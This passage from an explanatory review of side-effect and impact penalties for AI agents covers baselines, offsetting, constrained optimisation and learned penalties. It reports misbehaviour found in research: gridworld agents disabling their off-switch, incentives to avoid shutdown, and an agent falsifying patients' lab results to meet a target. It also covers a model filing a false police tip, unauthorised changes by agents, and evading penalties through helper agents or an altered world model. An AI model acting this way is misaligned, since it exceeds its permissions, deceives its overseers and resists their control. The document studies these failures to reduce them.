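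The two-state toothbrushing example shows what this extra work would achieve when the harm is already known. Its two states are fresh and tired, and each can be reached from the other in one decision. If γ_r is 1, relative reachability doesn't penalise prompts at all, because tiredness is reversible. If γ_r is 0.9, it penalises every prompt by 0.05. A weight between 100 and 600 turns that into a penalty of 5 to 30 seconds, the range in which a one-step learner alternates correctly. But the designer can find this range only by knowing how much brushing time is lost to tiredness, and the measure would give the same 0.05 if none were lost.

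AUP can do better if the auxiliary reward is brushing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the long-run values of prompting and resting differ by 15.8 seconds for a fresh user and 9.2 seconds for a tired one. Without AUP's scaling, any penalty weight between about 0.54 and 1.9 gives the right schedule. However, an agent that has learned these values doesn't need a penalty, because it can choose the action with the higher value.

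Designers who use impact measures still have to decide what matters. Lindner and colleagues argue that existing measures need some notion of value, because a change can be good or neutral as well as bad. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others in relative reachability, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This would bring in human preferences but require more information from people.

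*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-tasks method preserve the agent's own options, not those of the people around it. Preserving the agent's options often preserves other people's too, as with a vase that both might want to use. But if a user finds an app's prompts unpleasant and keeps responding to them, the app can still achieve everything it could before, so the annoyance goes unpenalised unless a designer names it.

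## How do impact measures handle harm that arrives later?

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the gridworld tests. However, it compares each action with only one step of doing nothing, so it can miss damage that takes longer to appear.

### A vase on a moving belt

Suppose an agent moves a vase from a shelf to a conveyor belt and then stands still. Two steps later, the vase falls off the end and breaks. As in the earlier room, breaking the vase makes four of the ten states unreachable, so relative reachability should give a penalty of 0.4.

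| Step | Agent's action | Vase afterwards | Vase if the agent had done nothing at this step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the vase on the belt | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the shelf | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | Intact, at the end of the belt | The same | 0 |
| 3 | Nothing | Broken | Broken | 0 |

At step 1, the agent could still take the vase off, so it has lost no options. At steps 2 and 3, it does nothing, which is also the baseline the measure compares it with. Krakovna and colleagues point out that by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of that baseline.

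In a later paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase dropped from a tall building. A measure that compares states feature by feature would miss the harm when the vase is dropped, because a falling vase is still whole. A measure of lost options should register it at once, since the agent can no longer get the vase back. But measures of lost options fail when the agent could still prevent the harm at the next step and doesn't.

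In the off-switch test used by Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250, so disabling the switch should bring a penalty of about 250. But by their calculation the one-step penalty is only 1, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next. This is why the model-free version of AUP failed the test. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1, and with such a weight it did not reach its goal in any of the worlds.

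### Projecting both branches forward

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent takes no further action. The measure compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. In the vase example, the vase is broken after two steps in the first rollout but intact in the second, so the measure penalises the action that put the vase on the belt.

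Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V(s_k)$$

Here s_k is the state after k steps of inaction from s, and V is the agent's ability to reach some target state or earn some auxiliary reward. (The paper also gives a recursive version, which has an extra factor of 1 − γ and doesn't match this definition.) The measure applies its usual comparison to RV instead of V.

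If the vase breaks after k steps, the penalty is 0.4γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a delay of two steps gives a penalty of 0.32, and a delay of twenty gives 0.05.

The average also shrinks the penalty for temporary harm. In the two-state toothbrushing example, tiredness lasts only until the next rest. At γ = 0.9, it lowers the user's long-run value by 15.8 seconds. If the measure uses brushing as its auxiliary reward, the two rollouts differ by this amount at the first step and by nothing afterwards, so the penalty is a tenth of 15.8, or about 1.6 seconds. A permanent loss of the same size would count in full. Multiplying the weight by ten would compensate, but it would also make the penalty for every lasting change ten times as large.

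### What the agent has to predict

An inaction rollout requires a model of how the world changes when the agent does nothing. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, notes that this is only a partial model, because it doesn't have to predict the results of the agent's other actions. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name.)

However, Krakovna and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, used a perfect model in their tests. Their recursive method also assumed that nothing in the world is random, so they couldn't use it in the off-switch world. In their later paper, the agent estimated the baseline from its own experience of doing nothing. In states where it hadn't tried doing nothing, it assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact baseline, but only in small gridworlds.

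The designer also has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollout made little difference as long as it covered the relevant events. A designer who doesn't know what the harm is can't easily tell how long the rollout needs to be. Naiff and Goel list the length of the window as an unsolved problem.

A general penalty therefore catches delayed harm only if the agent can predict it. The burden cost in Oralytics needs only a record of recent prompts and brushing, because the designers had already predicted the harm when they chose its thresholds. To catch the same harm with rollouts, the app would need to know how a prompt changes a user's responsiveness and how that user recovers when the app sends no prompts. These are much the same dynamics that Trella and colleagues didn't expect to be able to learn from their data.

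### Harm already under way

Even a perfect rollout can leave the agent with no reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. In an example from the later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The rollout correctly predicts this and penalises the agent for opening the door. But from then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

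The table gives the total penalties if a broken vase again counts as 0.4, the discount factor is close to 1, and the agent's own position is ignored.

| Penalty | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, gains and losses | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Inaction since the start | 0.4 at every step after the vase breaks | 0 |

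If the measure counts gains as well as losses, saving the vase is a second deviation and doubles the penalty. Vika gives a more alarming example, in which a car has accelerated and will keep moving by default while a pedestrian crosses at a red light ahead. The stepwise penalty was already applied when the car accelerated, so running the light adds nothing, while braking would probably add a further penalty. A baseline of inaction since the start gives the right incentive in both examples, because the door stays shut and the car never moves there.

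### Undoing the task and stopping other people

The inaction baseline has its own fault, *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes what it has done to bring the world closer to the baseline. Most measures with that baseline failed the gridworld test with a vase on a belt for this reason. In the baseline, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks, so the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt once it has its reward.

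Krakovna and colleagues found an exception when the measure counts only lost options and ignores how long it takes to regain them. Taking the vase off the belt then incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But in their tests with the inaction baseline, measures that counted only losses also let the agent disable its off-switch.

*Interference*, as when the agent takes a customer's sushi off the belt, has a formal definition in the later paper by Krakovna and colleagues. Remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the side-effect term. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy π then earns more from the starting state than the baseline policy π′:

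$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

They prove that their future-tasks bonus with a baseline never creates this incentive if nothing in the world is random. Here is how the baselines compare:

| Baseline | Interferes with others? | Undoes its task? | Response to delayed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Not in the vase test | Penalty for as long as the damage lasts |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes, with most measures | Penalty for as long as the damage lasts |
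| Stepwise, one step | No | No | Can miss it |
| Stepwise with rollouts | No | No | Penalty when it starts, but no reason to prevent it afterwards |

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Closing the door undoes an effect the agent needed only to get to the store, but putting the vase back undoes the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages both actions, and the inaction baseline encourages both.

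Vika suggests using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing the task. The agent would earn 1 point at every step while the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for the rescue. If the deviation is 0.4 per step, the agent then leaves the vase safe as long as the weight λ is below 2.5. Lindner and colleagues raise three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

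Vika instead proposes restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, while the open door still counts as a deviation because the agent hasn't yet reached the store. This method requires rewards that come only when the agent achieves something, and it still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, then preventing the agent from undoing those consequences while allowing it to undo others. They leave open how this would work for tasks without a goal state.

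Naiff and Goel would accept some offsetting over a short window but warn against reversing old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses a similar concern. It asks people to compare how well two agents dealt with existing harm, and its criteria include whether the repair caused new harm. A baseline isn't enough to judge this, because it gives only the agent's distance from some other state.

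### What counts as doing nothing?

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when an agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent has no reason to avoid spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley add that a stepwise baseline may favour inaction just when safety requires the agent to act. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction since the start can be equally dangerous if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

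Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues reply that it represents only what happens by default, so that the agent doesn't get a penalty for events it didn't cause. This reply works for a robot that enters a room where other people are busy, but it is weaker for a driver, because letting go of the wheel does cause the crash.

Lindner and colleagues also object to using inaction as the rollout policy. A robot that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare to land, so the rollout makes a safe jump look dangerous. They suggest letting the rollout follow the agent's current policy instead, though this requires a full model of the world, which inaction rollouts don't need. The stricter inaction test also has some merit, because if people may switch an agent off at any moment, the agent should avoid starting things that are safe only if it finishes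 them.

Work from 2026 mostly changes the default action and keeps the comparison. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each action its own safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The agent's operator can't change the default after seeing the price. The charge for action a with default a⁰ is

$$c(a) = \rho\big(L^{a,\pi}\big) - \rho\big(L^{a^0,\pi}\big)$$

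where L is the final loss, ρ is a measure of risk, and π is the policy that both branches follow afterwards. Because L is the loss at the end, the charge includes delayed harm, and the agent doesn't have to freeze after its first action. The method still needs a simulator, a causal model or logged data to predict both branches, and someone has to define the loss.

Chen also addresses harm that builds up through many small actions. The system keeps a running total E of exposure, such as the amount of money at risk, and charges Φ(E after) − Φ(E before) for each action, where Φ is a function that never decreases. The charges add up to the difference between the final and initial values of Φ, so an agent can't lower the total by splitting one large action into small ones. This works only within a fixed category of actions whose exposure the system can observe, and a designer has to choose what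 to count, as with dosage in Oralytics.

Another option is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that measures an agent against one that always delegates to a human. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also lets the agent defer as its cautious action. Its penalty compares scores for single actions, so it detects delayed harm only if the evaluators foresee it. The stepwise penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* does not use a rollout.

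### Changes that people want, and changes that don't matter

Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact measure needs some notion of value. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty is lower for a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste than for one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight can't fix this, because a higher weight only brings the plant closer to shutting down. A penalty on change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

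Supporters reply that measures of lost options already capture some of what people care about. Vika argues that hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly away, so hitting the pedestrian counts for more. In the comments on the post, Koen Holtman asks whether such a measure could weigh a person against some number of pigeons or cats. Alex Turner replies that some effects depend on human values, and that others, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too far away to affect the agent's options. Turner cares more about using impact measures to stop an AI from gaining catastrophic amounts of power, and thinks this may not require knowledge of human values.

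Naiff and Goel reply that people could teach an AI what counts as impact, which may be easier than teaching it what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact but disagreed about whether it was desirable. If people disagree about impact, the AI can use the highest estimate. This seems right for avoiding disasters, but it doesn't help with the chemical plant, where a harmless change may be larger than a harmful one.

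Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects. Any movement may eventually alter the weather, so an agent that predicts well would find that almost every action changes the world a great deal. Lindner and colleagues conclude that such an agent will either do nothing or, if the penalty has a lower weight, have too little reason to avoid real harm. They favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, instead of two specific histories, so that random disturbances average out.

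Averaging over random events can hide an agent's impact, however. In an example from the later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent neither to stop the visitor when this would happen nor to break the vase when it wouldn't. If the agent always stops the visitor but breaks the vase itself one time in ten, the probability of a broken vase is still 10%, so comparing probabilities shows no impact. Comparing histories with the same random events would reveal both faults, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

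### Helpers and the agent's own beliefs

Naiff and Goel explain that AUP and relative reachability measure only the agent's own abilities, so an agent may get around them by building another AI or persuading a person to act for it. If the measure penalises increases in the agent's abilities, a helper can gain those abilities instead. This works only if the helper acts outside the agent's control and the measure doesn't heavily penalise creating it. Measures that penalise only losses don't have this weakness, though they can fail the off-switch test.

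A measure based on features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, doesn't depend on who caused a change, so an agent can't avoid the penalty by using helpers. Naiff and Goel think it would also work better than a reachability measure when an agent gains power. A powerful agent can do a lot of damage while keeping all its own options open, so a reachability measure wouldn't penalise it.

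The agent calculates the penalty with its own model of the world. If that model is wrong, the agent can cause harm it didn't expect. Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent could lower its penalty by changing its model so that its actions appear harmless. In 2023, they found little research on either problem.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of a decision as how much better the outcome would have been under a default decision. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an observer can use an AI's behaviour to set limits on how much harm the AI itself expects a decision to cause. This could help reveal an agent that knowingly accepts harm, but not one that fails to foresee delayed damage, because that agent would expect no harm.

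## How should the size of a penalty be set, and can the penalty be learned?

Every penalty described so far needs a weight, and a badly chosen weight can make a good penalty ineffective or harmful. In the two-state toothbrushing example, the app keeps tiring its user if the penalty for a prompt is less than 5 seconds, and never prompts if it is more than 30 seconds. The Oralytics team could search for weights in simulation because it had already decided what harm to simulate. A team without such a simulation needs another way to choose the weight.

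Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight usually has to convert units too. An app can subtract a burden penalty in seconds directly from seconds of brushing, but a loss of reachable states has no obvious equivalent in seconds or in whatever other unit the agent's reward uses.

### Setting a limit and letting the penalty adjust

It is often easier to name a limit than a price. A clinician may have no idea whether a prompt should cost 40 seconds or 80, but can say that people should get no more than one a day on average. A *constrained Markov decision process* puts the problem in this form. Each action has a reward and a separate cost, and the agent should find the policy π that solves

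$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \alpha$$

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and α the limit. The cost can measure harm or just count actions.

A common way to solve this turns the limit back into a penalty. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − α), where λ is called the *Lagrange multiplier*. Nobody has to choose λ, because the software updates it as the agent learns:

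$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - \alpha)\big)$$

The penalty weight λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

In the toothbrushing example, suppose the cost is the share of decisions at which the app sends a prompt, and the limit is 0.5, or one prompt a day. The software updates λ weekly with η = 4, and the one-step learner already has accurate estimates of the gain from prompting.

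| Week | λ (seconds per prompt) | Share of decisions with a prompt | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| 4 onwards | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |

From week 4, the learner alternates between prompting and resting. Over ten weeks it collects 1,705 seconds, compared with 725 without a penalty and 2,100 if it had alternated from the start.

The method found a good penalty because 0.5 happens to be the right limit. With a limit of 1, λ would stay at zero and the app would prompt every time. With a limit of 0.6, λ never settles. It drifts down to 4.8, the app prompts at all 14 opportunities that week, and λ jumps to 6.4. Four weeks of alternation follow before the cycle repeats. The average is exactly 0.6, but every fifth week the app still prompts at every opportunity, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

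Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) combined this update with neural networks in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their agent learns from the reward minus λ times the cost. Its estimates of long-run value change fastest, its policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the agent has time to adapt to the current penalty before λ changes much.

They tested the method on six simulated robots that had to move while keeping their average torque, the turning force of their motors, below 25% to spare the motors. Each entry gives the final torque and then the reward:

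| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

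The same fixed weight left two robots over the limit and reduced the half-cheetah's reward to nothing. With the adjusted weight, three of the six robots met the limit and the other three ended slightly over it. However, the walker earned less than a fifth of what it earned with no penalty, even though it met the limit without one. An adjustable penalty can evidently still push the agent towards a poor policy that it then doesn't leave.

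Tessler and colleagues prove that their method ends with a policy whose cost is within the limit if, roughly, an agent that keeps lowering its cost can't get stuck above that limit. This condition is plausible for a robot that can rest its motors or an app that can stay silent. But the proof covers only the final policy, and the agent may break the limit many times while it learns. The robots trained for a million steps in a simulator, whereas Oralytics made about 10,000 decisions, all of which affected real people.

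*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies almost the same update after every action once a system is in use. It proves that the long-run rate of harm converges to the chosen target or below, if a high enough weight makes the agent safe. The update depends on whether each action did harm, and when harm is delayed, people may not find that out for weeks.

With a limit, the designer decides what counts as harm by choosing the cost and α. If the limit applies to the average over all users, the app can meet it by sending half of them two prompts a day and the rest none. A separate limit for each user prevents this. Such limits are easy to enforce when the cost is a count of prompts, but much harder when the cost is an estimate of each person's fatigue.

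### Measuring the harm in a long experiment

A team with enough users can measure the delayed harm and use the result as the penalty. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this for *ads blindness*, in which people who have seen poor ads become less likely to click on later ones.

The obvious experiment is to show one group of users more ads than another for several months. But the difference in clicks then combines the immediate effect of having more ads on the page with the gradual change in the users. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the site. The team found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

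The team changed the experiment instead. After the months of different treatment, both groups see the same ads again, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw before. This gives a result only at the end, so to follow the change as it happens, the team also picks a new random group each day from people who normally see the usual number of ads, and shows them the extra ads. That day, this group and the long-exposed group see the same ads and differ only in the ads they saw before.

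*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that, across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. Hohnhold and O'Brien attribute the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, and could therefore predict the long-term effect of a new design from short-term measurements.

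In 2011 Google used the results to change its ad-ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. The change resembles the Oralytics cost term, because the software still decides one page at a time but includes an estimate of later harm. Google also used the results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

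The designers of a brushing app could set its penalty in the same way. Suppose one group gets one prompt a day for three months and another gets two. Both groups then get one prompt a day, and at first the second group brushes for 4 seconds less per session. With two sessions a day, each extra prompt reduced later brushing by 8 seconds, so the penalty per prompt should be 8. This assumes that the harm had levelled off and that every extra prompt contributed equally. The second assumption would be wrong if people suddenly tire of prompts at some threshold.

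Few health apps could run this experiment, because brushing varies so much between people that detecting a 4-second difference would take at least 1,600 people per group. Even Google had little data for its predictive model, since each data point was a study of about three months. The team preferred simple, interpretable models, partly to avoid overfitting.

A penalty measured on one service may not suit another. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed separate experiments to measure how the number of ads changes LinkedIn members' behaviour over time. On Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 1,810 participants a browser extension that hid 82% of ads, and time on the platform rose by only 6%. This is consistent with Google's findings, because people can learn to ignore ads without leaving,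 but it shows how much the measured harm depends on the outcome the company picks. If the outcome is clicks, the penalty leaves out any annoyance that doesn't change clicking.

Google's measurements also describe whole groups of users, not individuals. Suppose a prompt reduces one person's later brushing by 14 seconds and has no effect on another's, and the app applies the average penalty of 7 seconds to both. The app will then send the first person prompts that gain between 7 and 14 seconds, even though they do that person more harm than good. It will also withhold prompts that gain less than 7 seconds from the second person, whom they would help.

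### Starting strong and easing off

Setting a limit on a named harm or running an experiment does not help with harms that nobody has thought of. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight on this penalty and lowering it until the agent does its task. They see the weight as roughly expressing how strongly the designer suspects that the stated reward is wrong.

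In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never reaches the goal if the penalty weight λ is above 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can earn none of its auxiliary rewards. Once scaled, that loss is a penalty of exactly 1, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. They used a default λ of 0.67. In the world with a crate, the side effects returned when λ was small.

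This procedure needs no data about harm. The designer only has to check whether the agent does its task, and the agent is most cautious in the early trials. Krakovna and colleagues later chose the weights in their study of future tasks on the same principle.

Lindner and colleagues warn, however, that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In the toothbrushing example, a designer who starts at 64 seconds and subtracts 30 each time tries 64, 34 and 4, and misses the whole useful range. Halving each time gives 64, 32 and 16, which works. But halving can fail if the top of the useful range is less than twice the bottom, and Lindner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the range can be very small.

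Sometimes no penalty weight λ makes the agent do the task and avoid the side effect. For example, a task might earn 1 but unavoidably make eight of a room's ten states unreachable, which gives a relative-reachability penalty of 0.8λ. The agent does the task only if λ is below 1.25. If a shortcut saves time worth 0.2 but makes one more state unreachable, the agent avoids it only if λ is above 2, so no weight meets both conditions. In general, if a side effect earns more per unit of impact than the task does, the method can't prevent it without also preventing the task.

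The person who decides when the task is done also decides how much harm, as defined by the impact measure, to accept. In a shared home, someone who wants spotless floors would keep lowering a cleaning robot's penalty weight after someone who cares about the vases would have stopped, so no single weight can satisfy both.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask a person when the penalty is high, which may help when the penalty conflicts with the task.

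### Learning the penalty from feedback

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) has the agent learn from people which actions do harm. It also replaces the weight with *slack*, the amount of task performance that the user will give up to avoid side effects. The agent first works out how well it could do the task, then minimises harm among the policies that stay within the slack. Slack is in the same units as task performance, so nobody has to express the harm of, for example, a dirty rug in minutes.

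*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer account of the work, shows how to calculate the slack. The software solves the task normally, then solves it again with every harmful action removed. The difference between the two solutions is the smallest slack that avoids all harm. If a robot needs 20 moves to push a box across a rug and 23 to go around it, the slack is 3 moves. If the user accepts only 2 extra moves, the rug will get somewhat dirty. However, the agent will use all its slack even if the last part prevents very little harm.

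Researchers compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds, one with a box and a rug and the other with a car that can splash pedestrians. They used a statistical model to extend the feedback to situations nobody had judged.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Scores randomly chosen actions | People rarely know exact numbers |
| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action | Treats mild and severe harm alike |
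| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | Leaves out mild harm |
| Corrections | Watches the agent and steps in | Needs constant attention |
| Demonstrations | Shows how to do the task | Gives no information about situations outside the demonstration |

Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced harm after 500 queries. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they didn't always prevent harm, even when the agent got more of them. This is partly because the agent treats any action that differs from the demonstration as harmful, when several actions may be fine.

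Strict approval became less useful when some harm was unavoidable, because the agent couldn't tell which harm was worse. And no feedback worked well if the agent's description of its surroundings left out the relevant feature. An agent that can't distinguish rug from bare floor gets conflicting answers about what looks like the same action. (If a rug covers the whole floor, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest asking a person to change the room, for example by taking the rug away.)

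This method would be hard to apply to a user who is tired of prompts, because it covers only harm that appears immediately after an action and that the software can attribute to that action. A person can object to a splash, but probably can't say which of last week's prompts made them stop paying attention. If the state included dosage, users could perhaps judge a prompt as one too many, but they would be reporting their annoyance, not how much brushing was lost.

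The experiments also allowed up to 7,000 queries, far more than most people would answer, and every question adds to the burden.

The people who give the feedback decide what counts as harm, and Saisubramanian and colleagues treat tolerance for side effects as specific to each user. Learning a separate penalty for each person accounts for these differences but requires many more questions. Pooling the answers produces a penalty for an average user, which falls somewhere in between when one person approves an action that another rejects. Gazi and colleagues point out that preferences can also change between deployments, so a learned penalty may go out of date.

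### Learning from the state in which people left the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to learn people's preferences without asking them. If a robot enters a room where someone has been living and a fragile vase is still intact, that person has probably been walking around it. The robot can infer that they care about the vase, even if its instructions don't mention it.

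Their algorithm considers what the person, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived. For each candidate set of preferences θ, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{past paths ending in } s_0} p(\text{path} \mid \theta)$$

It then picks the θ that makes the present state most likely. The robot maximises a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and its stated reward. Shah and colleagues compared it with two impact penalties in small gridworlds:

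| World | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Train that needs a new battery | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Keeps it running |
| Apples to pick, with no stated reward | Does nothing useful | Does nothing useful | Picks them |
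| Vase far from Alice's route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The penalty for any change leads the robot to break the train, because a broken train stays where it was. Both impact penalties also discourage the robot from using up a battery. The algorithm infers from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wants the train to run, so it can allow a side effect that she would welcome.

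The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice never had a reason to go near that vase, so its survival is no evidence that she cares about it. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she might have broken the vase. The method can miss larger things for a similar reason. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so its presence is no evidence that they want it.

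The method needs only one observation of the world, but it also requires a model of how the world works and an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the method learns little. If it is too long, the method still tends to learn what to avoid, but may infer that someone who picked only two apples didn't much want them. The method also leaves open how to set the weight, since Shah and colleagues tuned the balance between inferred preferences and stated reward by hand.

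*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the known rules of the world with learned models that run backwards from the present state. This let the method work beyond tiny worlds, and it could reproduce a specific skill of a simulated robot from a single state. However, that state came from an expert that performed the skill perfectly, whereas the state of a real home results from a mixture of intentions, accidents and neglect.

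For a phone app, notification settings might provide similar evidence. Someone who has silenced most of their apps probably dislikes interruptions, but someone who has never opened the settings page may not mind them or may not know the page exists.

The method gives most influence to whoever shaped the surroundings. In a shared house, that may be the person who tidies most, and a robot could mistake their preferences for everyone's. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals and finding the preferences they share, such as not breaking things, but leave this to future work. This would help more with avoiding broken vases than with limiting notifications, because people mostly agree about broken vases but differ widely in how many notifications they will tolerate.

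## Do side-effect penalties work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, that chooses and uses software tools to do things like send emails, edit files or change database records. Penalties can reduce the harm these agents do if a test already detects that harm. The most direct evidence comes from a study that stated the penalty in the agents' instructions without retraining them.

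### Finished tasks and damaged records

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make changes that nobody authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket as well as replying to a customer's email when asked only to reply. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of the changes the user has permitted, and a program compares this list with what the agent did. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change.

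Among runs that met their goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes. But this counts runs on 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent should ask a question before changing anything. Every run on these tasks is counted as successful because they have no goal to fail. Without them, the rate is 4.1%. The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met about 88% of goals, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

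Agents sometimes damage records to pass a check. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) put agents under pressure to reach targets. One agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It overwrote the lab results of 25 others with values below the cut-off and called this a data correction. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation of ethical, legal or safety rules ranged from 0% to 62.8%. In such cases a penalty has to outweigh the reward for reaching the target, unlike with a stray comment on a ticket, which earns the agent nothing.

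Unwanted actions also occur outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several on real websites, including the submission of a sensitive form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a police form with an invented sighting. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The list of banned actions was incomplete, as Armstrong and Levinstein argued such lists will be. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

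### Agents that do each other favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty on pairs of agents working on shared code. Each agent has its own task and can edit only the files it owns. One agent needs a change to a file the other owns, and is supposed to ask a reviewer. The reviewer stops responding, but the file's owner can still make the change as a favour.

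Some of the tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks software that belongs to an absent team. For example, an agent needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits everyone to 100. Raising the limit for everyone harms another team. Every trap has a safe alternative, which in this case is to add a separate setting for the requester. The tests that the agents can run still pass after a harmful change.

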